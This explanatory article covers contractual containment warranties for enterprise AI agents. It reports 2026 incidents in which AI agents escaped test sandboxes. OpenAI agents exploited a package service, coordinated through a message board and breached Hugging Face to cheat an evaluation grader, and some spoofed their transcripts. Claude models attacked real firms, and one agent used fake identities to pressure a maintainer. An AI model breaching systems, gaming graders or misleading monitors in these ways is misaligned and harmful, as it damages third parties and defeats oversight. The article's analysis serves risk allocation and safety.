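# Containment warranties and isolation clauses in enterprise AI contracts

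## What a containment warranty promises

A containment warranty is a vendor's contractual promise to a business buyer that the AI models or agents it sells will operate inside a defined boundary, with stated controls on what they can reach. An agent here is a model with tools that let it run code, browse the web or work in someone's accounts. The warranty appears in the contract alongside older promises about uptime, personal data and copyright.

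Lawyers began to recommend containment warranties in July 2026. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, an alert from the US law firm Saul Ewing, Kohel told enterprise buyers to seek express warranties that "model evaluations and autonomous agent workflows operate within audited and strictly contained environments". The advice came in a summer when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorized access to other companies' production systems (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

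The warranty is one of several protections for the buyer. Vendors routinely limit their liability to twelve months' fees, so for isolation failures Kohel suggests a super-cap (a higher limit for named kinds of breach) or a carve-out. The contract should also specify who pays for repairs to a third party's systems, forensic work and notification, because standard indemnities often cover only infringement claims. It should require the vendor to give notice when it detects a containment failure or the misuse of credentials, for example within 24 to 48 hours. Before signing, the buyer should ask how the vendor isolates its test environments, restricts outbound traffic and stops an agent that misbehaves, since the usual security questionnaires and audit reports were not designed for software that can find its own way around a control. Kohel also suggests that buyers list which of their AI tools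 can act on their own and check whether their insurance covers a sandbox escape.

The package is sensible, but its central sentence is too vague to be a contract clause because it does not specify who audits or against what standard. "Strictly contained" is even harder to turn into a clause, because an agent that can reach nothing outside its environment is of little use to most buyers. They can instead ask for a boundary with known openings, which takes some technical vocabulary to describe.

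### Sandbox, egress and allowlist

Tarnfield Supply, a fictional distributor of plumbing parts, pays a vendor $1.2 million a year for a hosted agent service. Every night an agent matches the day's supplier invoices against Tarnfield's purchase orders. It reads both from the accounting system, downloads a small open-source program that extracts figures from PDF files, looks up the euro rate on a central bank's website, and leaves a list of mismatches for the accounts team.

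The vendor runs the agent's code in a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as "a restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software from accessing any system resource it isn't authorized to use. The PDF program can therefore open Tarnfield's invoices but not another customer's.

An AI model often runs outside the sandbox used to contain it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the institute tests agents. The model and the testing software both run outside the sandbox, and the software sends the model's commands into it. A clause promising that "the model operates within a sandbox" would be inaccurate for such a system, since only the model's actions happen inside. UK AISI also grades isolation separately on which tools the model may use, how well the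 sandbox protects the machine underneath it, and what the sandbox can contact over the network, so a vendor could do well on one and badly on another.

Egress is network traffic from an environment to systems outside it. Companies commonly limit it with firewall rules, as MITRE's *Outbound Traffic Filtering* explains. Tarnfield's agent needs egress to the site that hosts the PDF program, to the central bank, and to Tarnfield's own accounting system. The accounting system is easy to overlook because the buyer thinks of it as "inside".

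An allowlist (the older term is whitelist) names the outside destinations an environment may contact, and the network controls block everything else. Tarnfield's list has three entries. If a forged invoice contained a hidden instruction to send the supplier file to any other address, the controls would block the request even if the agent tried to follow it.

An allowlist controls where an agent's traffic can go, but does much less to control what that traffic does when it arrives. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, buyers of its coding agent Codex can limit the agent to the types of web request that normally read data. This helps, but Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns that fetching a page can change data on some sites.

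A list also may not stay short. On Anthropic's hosted service, a buyer that wants software packages installed in advance must switch on a setting that opens 36 registries and code-hosting addresses. Anthropic maintains that set and can change it. Installing one PDF program this way would increase Tarnfield's list from three entries to 38.

### Three environments

Kohel's sentence uses one promise to cover both "model evaluations" and "agent workflows", although they happen in different places under different people's control. It also does not clearly cover the buyer's own systems.

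The test environment is where the vendor or its evaluation partner trains and evaluates models, often with product safeguards switched off. The vendor and its partner control all of it, and Tarnfield normally can't see into it. Some of the work is deliberately risky. UK AISI increasingly runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape its sandbox, and has helped outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research adopt the same tools. When a test environment fails, the likely victim is whoever owns the system the model reaches, and that owner may have no contract with the vendor. Tarnfield would usually have lost nothing. Yet the failures that prompted the July proposal happened in this environment, where a buyer's warranty is least likely to yield damages.

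The agent runtime is the vendor-hosted environment in which the agent does the buyer's work, and the vendor and buyer share control of it. Anthropic gives each session a fresh sandbox and enforces the network rules, while the buyer chooses between "limited" networking, which works from an allowlist, and "unrestricted". According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, the default is unrestricted for environments created through the API and limited for those set up in Claude Studio. OpenAI starts Codex with the agent's internet access off, but set-up scripts run with full access before the agent takes over, so a warranty that "the runtime" blocks all outbound traffic to destinations not on the allowlist would be false during set-up.

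If the agent runtime fails, the buyer is most at risk, because files and credentials can leave the sandbox. Outsiders are also at risk, since the agent acts on their sites in the buyer's name. Anthropic tells its customers that "model behavior is not a security control", and that an agent may try another way after a site blocks its request. A buyer therefore has good reason to want promises about the network rather than about how well the agent will behave. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar approach for its own staff's agents, with a network policy that permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

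An agent's sandboxes can also run outside the vendor's infrastructure. Customers quoted in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* run them with other providers, such as Daytona and Vercel, while Anthropic runs the agent itself. A vendor in that position does not operate the containment boundary and will not want to warrant it.

The buyer environment is made up of the buyer's own systems and accounts that the agent is connected to. For Tarnfield, that means the accounting system, and the boundary depends mostly on whether the agent's login has permission only to read invoices or also to approve payments. Tarnfield sets those permissions, and if they are too broad, the losses fall on Tarnfield, its suppliers and its customers. But the buyer's control is incomplete here too, because the vendor largely determines whether the agent keeps to its permissions. Many contracts nevertheless leave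 the buyer with the legal consequences when it does not. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) is about this mismatch.

Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents* notes that risk may arise in the model, the application, the hosting or the customer's own set-up. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk of its consequences. By that principle, the vendor would bear more of the risk from the test environment and Tarnfield more of the risk from the accounting permissions, but the parties will argue over the runtime.

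### The documents of the deal

An enterprise AI contract usually consists of several documents, and a containment promise is worth more in some than in others. The May 2025 online version of OpenAI's Services Agreement is a reasonable example.

The master agreement holds the general terms on use, payment, warranties, liability and disputes. The order form records the details of each purchase, such as the product, the number of users and the fees, as Common Paper's *Order Form* sets out. A security annex lists the vendor's protective measures. In its annex, OpenAI commits to blocking unauthorized network traffic, commissioning penetration tests at least once a year, and keeping testing systems separate from production systems, among other things. The last commitment appears under a heading about separating data collected for different purposes, so although it sounds like containment, it falls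 well short of a promise about where a model under test can connect.

The data processing agreement governs personal data that the vendor handles for the buyer. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, OpenAI acts as a processor, meaning that it handles the data on the customer's behalf. Such an agreement would probably not cover an agent that damaged a third party's server without touching the buyer's data. Finally, the product documentation consists of the manuals and web pages that describe how the service works. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to this documentation "in all material respects", and its version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, keeps the same sentence. The pages on agent networking may therefore carry more legal weight than intended.

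When the documents conflict, the contract needs a ranking. In OpenAI's agreement the order form comes first, then terms for specific services, then the master agreement, then the company's policies. OpenAI can also revise the agreement and the policies by notice, but those revisions generally do not affect order forms that both sides have already signed. Both rules favor putting Tarnfield's containment warranty in the signed order form. Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement*, a free template, has a blank row for additional warranties among its key terms, with separate rows for the security policy, the service level, the claims that an indemnity covers, the liability cap and the super-cap. A containment warranty can go in the additional warranties row, so the parties need suitable wording rather than a new kind of contract.

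### One promise in five forms

A containment term can take several legal forms, and the choice of form can affect whether the buyer gets anything. A representation is a statement of fact, normally true or false as of the day it is made. A warranty is a promise that something is true or will stay true, and the buyer can claim for a breach without proving fault. A covenant is a promise to do or not do something. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, usually those from third parties' claims. A service level is a measured target with a remedy fixed in advance.

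Suppose that in the eighth month Tarnfield's vendor tests an update to the agent runtime and then installs it. The update contains a new flaw that lets agents reach destinations off the allowlist for one night. Tarnfield's agent, looking for a missing invoice, gets into a supplier's ordering system and cancels forty orders. The supplier claims $300,000 from Tarnfield, and Tarnfield spends $150,000 on investigators. All the wording below is illustrative.

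| Form | Illustrative wording | Tarnfield's position |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | "Vendor represents that, on the Effective Date, the agent runtime blocks all egress except to destinations on the Allowlist." | No claim. The statement was true at signing. |
| Warranty | "Vendor warrants that, throughout the Term, the agent runtime will block all egress except to destinations on the Allowlist." | A claim, however careful the vendor was, subject to the liability cap and any exclusion of indirect loss. |
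| Covenant | "Vendor will test every change to the egress controls of the agent runtime before installing it." | No claim. The vendor did test. |
| Indemnity | "Vendor will defend Buyer against third-party claims arising from egress to destinations off the Allowlist, and will pay any resulting damages." | The vendor handles the supplier's claim and pays what is due on it. Tarnfield bears its own $150,000. |
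| Service level | "Each month Vendor will block at least 99.9% of attempted connections to destinations off the Allowlist, or credit Buyer 5% of the monthly fee." | A $5,000 credit at most, and nothing if the month's figure stayed above 99.9%. |

The wording of a promise matters more than whether it is labeled a warranty, a covenant or a representation. If the vendor had covenanted that it "will block" all other egress, instead of that it will test its changes, the covenant would have been about as strict as the warranty. If the flaw had existed at signing, the representation would have been false and Tarnfield might have had a claim on it. Drafters often ask for a representation and a warranty together. OpenAI, for example, has its customers "represent and warrant" that they hold the rights to what they put into the service.

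Its promises to them take several forms. Conformity with the documentation is a warranty, and compliance with the security measures is a covenant. The indemnity in the master agreement is for intellectual property claims, so Tarnfield would have to deal with the supplier on its own. The form of a promise also affects how much Tarnfield can recover. Under OpenAI's terms, a warranty claim generally falls within a cap of twelve months' fees, up to $1.2 million for Tarnfield, but indemnity obligations do not. Mayer Brown therefore advises negotiating indemnities separately from caps, and warns that traditional indemnities may not cover claims arising from an agent's actions.

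Vendors will tend to prefer the weaker forms. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 1)*, from September 2025, describes contracts that commit to platform uptime and response times but avoid guaranteeing outcomes. It also describes contracts that borrow from outsourcing, where a vendor warrants that it has vetted its staff without accepting liability for everything they do. Percentage targets suit uptime, because an hour's outage usually does a fraction of the harm of a day's, but they suit containment badly, because one connection out of a hundred thousand can cause the entire loss. Under the sample service level in Common Paper's template, the buyer could leave with a refund only after the vendor missed its target in two consecutive months, or in more than three months in a year.

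## What happened when test environments failed in 2026

AI companies usually measure how well a model can attack computer systems before they release it. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These tests are meant to show what the model can do without its product safeguards, so the sandbox and network controls have to protect everyone else.

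Between July and September 2026, five organizations disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had acted against real companies or people. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment through previously unknown software flaws. In most of the others, someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests the connection was open on purpose.

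### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

The weak point was a shared service inside OpenAI's network that its sandboxes could use to fetch software packages. The service was connected to the internet so that it could download those packages, which meant the sandboxes' isolation depended on the service's security. The service was another company's commercial product, which OpenAI hosted itself.

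OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report trace the trouble to May 8, when an agent in training received a task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart gradually came to use the service as a message board. By May 26 some of them had reached the internet. An internal team noticed instances of this around the same time, but the leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the message board.

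On June 26, agents in a cyber evaluation gained administrator rights over the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Probably the most damaging fact in the account is that the test continued even though OpenAI had an alert and roughly the right explanation for it two weeks before the break-in.

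The agents' heavy traffic brought the service down on July 4. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It reported the flaw to the software's developer on July 6 and restarted cyber evaluations on July 7. By July 8 agents had used a different flaw in the same service to get back online.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents. From July 11 to July 13 agents broke into the company's production infrastructure. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

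The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, an evaluation OpenAI was running, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right flag but kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

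Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The company went public on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models or datasets. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems on July 19, and the next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

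In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through an internal service. This description of the design was accurate and mentioned the opening that the agents used. But a lawyer who had read it in June would have had little reason to ask whether the package service had its own internet connection. The statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. That was fair for the July 19 alert, but readers did not learn about the June 27 alert and the sightings in May until August 26.

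METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior. noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 took part in the attack. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed", which makes it harder to prove a containment failure from an agent's own record of its work.

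OpenAI states that the events did not affect its customers' data or the functioning and availability of its products. The agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on July 19, but that cluster supported testing, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a customer such as Tarnfield would have noticed. But at Hugging Face, agents read rows from users' private datasets and downloaded a private file from one user's account. They also got into four accounts on other services, by OpenAI's count in July, and took over an application run by a customer of the hosting company Modal.

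OpenAI has a reasonable argument that its products are safer than its test environment was. When it later reran the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A vendor could use these figures to resist a warranty about the agent runtime, but they are a poor defense of the test environment, where OpenAI had chosen to leave the protections off.

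### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases of unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, the earliest from April. It notified the organizations and its evaluation partner on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

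The partner was Irregular, a security company that builds test environments for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models could reach the internet without finding a flaw in the sandbox. Neither company noticed until the review.

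The worst of the three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that happened to belong to a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice system, found the real company instead and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records.

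Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

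None of the affected organizations had detected the activity. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted first learned of the break-in through a message from an AI developer it may never have done business with.

On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth, older case. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because the testing software was misconfigured. After seven more attempts to give up, it eventually found the open internet connection, entered a third party's machine, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model reached its text limit. Judging by its commands, the agent was trying to stop and the environment had no working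 way to let it, whereas buyers tend to think of a stop control as something a human uses on an agent that won't stop.

The July review missed this case because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. The second review is much more convincing than the first. But if Anthropic had certified on July 30 that it knew of three containment failures, it would have honestly reported too low a number.

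### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so they arguably had reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

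By September, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis and attributed the behavior to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

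Most of the new evidence came from reruns. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the original transcript and edited what the model saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the run, without the preceding history, were much more likely to think the system was real. The research model, which had behaved well in the original run, continued the attack in most of its reruns.

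In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the copy was a simulation and the models said so before acting. It also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to attack anything. Its product safeguards give some support to this view, since the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the filters that monitor autonomous work in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

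The July diagnosis suggested a simple remedy of closing the connection and writing clearer instructions. Closing the connection still makes sense after the September diagnosis, because Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Clearer instructions are harder to rely on when a model's reasoning can lead it to dismiss the evidence. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled the monitor too. These findings strengthen the case for buyers to seek contractual promises about network isolation.

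METR agreed to investigate all four cases independently, under an agreement that ran for an initial eight weeks.

### Irregular's other clients

Irregular ran similar tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and models from all three reached real systems.

On July 29, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate case. OpenAI (2026) described it in a statement on August 4. The test was supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration left the internet accessible, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

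Meta confirmed its case on August 5. Its model, Muse Spark, had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during testing. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta declined to say more about what the model did there, but a person familiar with the matter told Mann that it had changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) distinguished the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the unknown flaw at OpenAI, as Anthropic had.

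Google's case took longest to come out. Its Gemini models got into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it had notified all the relevant developers by late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise again involved a fictional company with a real company's name, and that the models stopped once they identified the businesses as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that they retrieved no information. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said her team had contacted the affected organizations.

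Google had not thought the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A vendor decides separately whether to tell the victims and whether to tell the public, and customers don't clearly belong to either group. Without a notice clause, a business that bought Gemini in August would have learned of the May incidents from news reports.

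In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it to exchange messages during a web research task. Outside researchers had already found about 18,000 posts there. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehavior and that the company was working on one.

It is unclear what Irregular and its clients had agreed. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the Gemini models were not supposed to be able to get online. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that each side had its own expectations for evaluations that typically had internet access. If the source is right, "misconfiguration" understates the problem, because a misconfigured system departs from a specification and the parties may never have agreed on one.

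### Internet access on purpose

Even the UK AI Security Institute, whose sandboxing tools other evaluators use, had an incident. Its *Incident Report* covers one evaluation that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

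No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute has found no resulting harm in the real world, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

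Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28 and shut down every run within an hour. The team caught this through general security monitoring, as there was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. OpenAI learned of its model's part on August 3.

This counts as a containment failure if a contract defines the boundary as a list of systems the agents had permission to attack, because they went outside that list 19 times. It does not if the boundary is a set of network controls, since those controls allowed the agents onto the open internet. The instructions named the practice networks and put several systems off limits, but they did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The institute had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

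### The cases compared

| Case | Isolation intended | Kind of gap | Who ran the environment | Time to detection | Who detected it | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | No internet, except packages through an internal service | Unknown flaws | OpenAI | 54 days from first internet access to the July 19 alert; 8 days from the production break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, some of its users, account holders elsewhere |
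| Anthropic, first three cases, from April | No internet | Open connection | Irregular | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic | Three organizations |
| Anthropic, fourth case, January | No internet | Open connection | Irregular | About seven months | Anthropic | A third party and one individual |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | No internet | Open connection | Irregular | Unclear; OpenAI learned on July 29 | Irregular | One website's owner |
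| UK AISI, July | Open internet, but attacks only on practice networks | Deliberate access | UK AISI | Three days | UK AISI | No harm found |
| Meta | No internet | Open connection | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | One company |
| Google, May | No internet | Open connection | Irregular | Two to three months | Probably Irregular | Three companies |

The detection times are not quite comparable. OpenAI's figure of 54 days runs to the alert that led to action, although some of its staff had seen the problem at the start. The delays at Anthropic and Google were long because nobody was looking. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular notified the other developers within days of hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI had made the connection with the help of Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face had noticed as little as the other victims did, several of these cases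 might still be unknown.

Five of the seven rows also list Irregular in the fourth column. The common cause of those failures lay with this subcontractor, which most enterprise customers had probably never heard of. A buyer that split its work between Anthropic and Google to avoid depending on one vendor would still have had two vendors whose models Irregular was testing. The table may overstate the number of victims, because three developers describe a fictional target with a real company's name, and it could have been the same company each time.

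## What vendors' standard terms and the US government's clause already say

Most buyers that ask for a containment warranty will be adding it to a contract the vendor wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their standard business terms, and neither company promises in its master agreement that its agents or its models under test will stay inside a boundary. Buyers that don't negotiate get these published terms. Large customers negotiate private versions, some of which may already contain such a promise.

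The US government has more bargaining power than most of these customers, and it wrote its own clause. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the federal government buy from. Its clause for AI language models took effect on October 19, 2026, and overrides vendors' terms where they conflict. But the clause mainly protects government data, and a private buyer would have to adapt it to cover containment.

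### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 online version of OpenAI's agreement and its security annex. OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from an automated contract tracker, quotes the same exclusion of indirect loss from that version and reports the same twelve-month cap.

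| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about the service | It will conform to the documentation in all material respects | None. Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to sign and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules |
| Disclaimer | Otherwise "as is" | "As is" and "as available" |
| Liability cap | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
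| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities, fees the customer owes | Indemnities |
| Indirect loss | No liability, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct, or breach of confidentiality, the security annex or the customer's usage restrictions | No liability, except under indemnities |
| Security commitments | An annex of listed measures | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures, in the data processing agreement |
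| Preview features | No warranty and no liability | Separate beta terms, which override the main terms |
| Sandboxing and test environments | Blocking of non-permitted traffic; separate testing and production environments | Nothing in the Commercial Terms |

OpenAI's documentation warranty probably covers its web page on agent internet access, because the agreement defines documentation to include what OpenAI "otherwise makes publicly available". If that page describes access as off by default and Tarnfield finds it on, Tarnfield has a claim. But the warranty doesn't give a date for the documentation, and OpenAI can rewrite the page, so a careful buyer would attach a dated copy to the order form.

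Anthropic's Commercial Terms contain no documentation warranty. Unlike the contracts that Morgan Lewis described, they also don't commit to uptime, since they offer the service "as available". Anthropic's data processing agreement promises to protect customer data with security measures appropriate to the risk. That promise could support a claim if an agent leaked Tarnfield's supplier file, but probably not if the agent damaged an outsider's server.

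Both caps count only money the customer has already paid, which can lower them in the first year of a contract. Tarnfield's fees are $100,000 a month. If it pays monthly and an agent escapes in the eighth month, the cap is $700,000 or $800,000, depending on whether Tarnfield has paid that month's bill.

### The security annex on the facts of July

OpenAI's security annex is the closest thing to a containment promise in either company's published terms. It commits OpenAI to firewalls that allow "a pre-established set of permissible traffic flows" and block the rest. A buyer might reasonably think this rules out what happened to Hugging Face.

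A customer would probably have struggled to prove a breach, because the agents got out through the package service, at least partly over routes that OpenAI permitted. It is also unclear how far the annex extends to research systems. Some of its commitments cover OpenAI's cloud infrastructure in general, but the annual penetration test covers "the Services", which the agreement defines as what customers can buy or use in their accounts. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to separate testing from production, since it reported no effect on the functioning of its products.

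The annex's liability terms are still worth copying. OpenAI accepts liability for indirect loss, up to the cap, when it breaches the annex, but not for an ordinary breach of the documentation warranty. A containment warranty would therefore be worth more if the contract treated it as one of the security measures. The warranty can stay in the signed order form, linked by wording such as "For the purposes of the limitation of liability, a breach of the containment warranty is a breach of the Security Measures."

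If an update to the annex materially weakens security "taken as a whole", the customer may terminate by giving notice within five business days of the update. When OpenAI materially reduces what the service can do, the five days instead run from the customer's receipt of a notice. A buyer that checks the security page once a month could easily lose the right to terminate over a security update before learning of the update.

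The standard terms also wouldn't have revealed Irregular's role. In its annex, OpenAI promises to formally assess all third-party vendors, but customers have no right to see the results. In its data processing agreement, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell customers about changes to its list of sub-processors (subcontractors that handle customers' personal data) and gives them 30 days to object. But a company that runs hacking tests against fictional targets doesn't need that data, so it probably wouldn't be on the list.

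The rights to notice and inspection have the same limit. OpenAI promises to report a personal data breach "without undue delay". Customers can ask once a year for the latest independent audit report on the controls for its commercial services. Where data protection law requires it, they can also inspect how OpenAI handles personal data, at most once a year and at their own expense. OpenAI may often provide a summary of its audit reports instead. None of these rights would clearly have entitled Tarnfield to be told about an escape from a test environment that didn't affect its data.

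OpenAI's agreement also excuses failures caused by conditions beyond its reasonable control. It lists events such as earthquakes, strikes and power failures, but a vendor might argue that an unknown flaw in another company's software also counts, as in the Hugging Face case. A containment warranty should rule out that defense, since unknown flaws are a large part of the risk it is meant to cover. The agreement also gives outsiders no rights, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not enforce a promise that OpenAI had made to Tarnfield.

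### The buyer's responsibility for its agent

The standard terms place most of the responsibility for an agent's conduct on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, cover "dots and related agentic features". Customers decide what access and authority to give these features, and are responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. Anthropic similarly makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

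OpenAI's wording contains no exception for a failure of its own controls. Suppose it applied on the night when Tarnfield's agent got past the allowlist and canceled forty of a supplier's orders. The vendor would argue that Tarnfield had chosen to use an agent and was responsible for its actions. Tarnfield would reply that the agent was not acting on Tarnfield's behalf when it broke into the supplier's system through a flaw in the vendor's network controls. Tarnfield has the better argument, but it would have to win in arbitration, which both companies' terms normally require.

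The supplier might sue the vendor instead. Under OpenAI's agreement, customers indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their "Customer Content", which includes the service's output. OpenAI could argue that the agent's commands were output and ask Tarnfield to cover the claim. Tarnfield's liability under that indemnity would be uncapped, unlike OpenAI's usual liability for breach of warranty. Anthropic asks customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers their inputs and certain prohibited uses but not outputs in general.

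A buyer negotiating a containment warranty should therefore ask for changes to these provisions too. Otherwise the vendor could promise in one document to contain the agent and rely on another to make the buyer responsible when it escapes. OpenAI's master agreement gives the order form priority, but that may not settle the conflict, because the service terms include a rule that they prevail over the customer's agreement. The parties could remove the doubt with wording such as: "The containment terms in this Order Form prevail over the Service Terms, including any term that makes Buyer responsible for an agent's actions."

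OpenAI warns that its beta services, which include anything labeled alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation, have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services, and it accepts no liability for them. The November service terms add that OpenAI does not warrant that content in these services will be secure. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which prevail over its main terms for the services they cover, also have a section on beta services. If Tarnfield switched on a preview version of a new browsing tool, the vendor could argue that the warranty did not cover anything the agent did with it. Tarnfield could ask the vendor to list any preview features in the agent service and to extend the warranty to those it enables by default.

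### What OpenAI asks of its own suppliers

OpenAI is also a large buyer of services, and its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) sets stricter terms for suppliers than OpenAI offers its customers.

| Subject | What suppliers owe OpenAI | What OpenAI owes customers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Within 48 hours, including suspected incidents | "Without undue delay", for personal data breaches |
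| Inspection | Review of relevant books, records and facilities, during the contract and for a year afterward | At most yearly, where data protection law requires it |
| Subcontractors | Safeguards at least as strict as the supplier's own | Comparable data protection duties for sub-processors |
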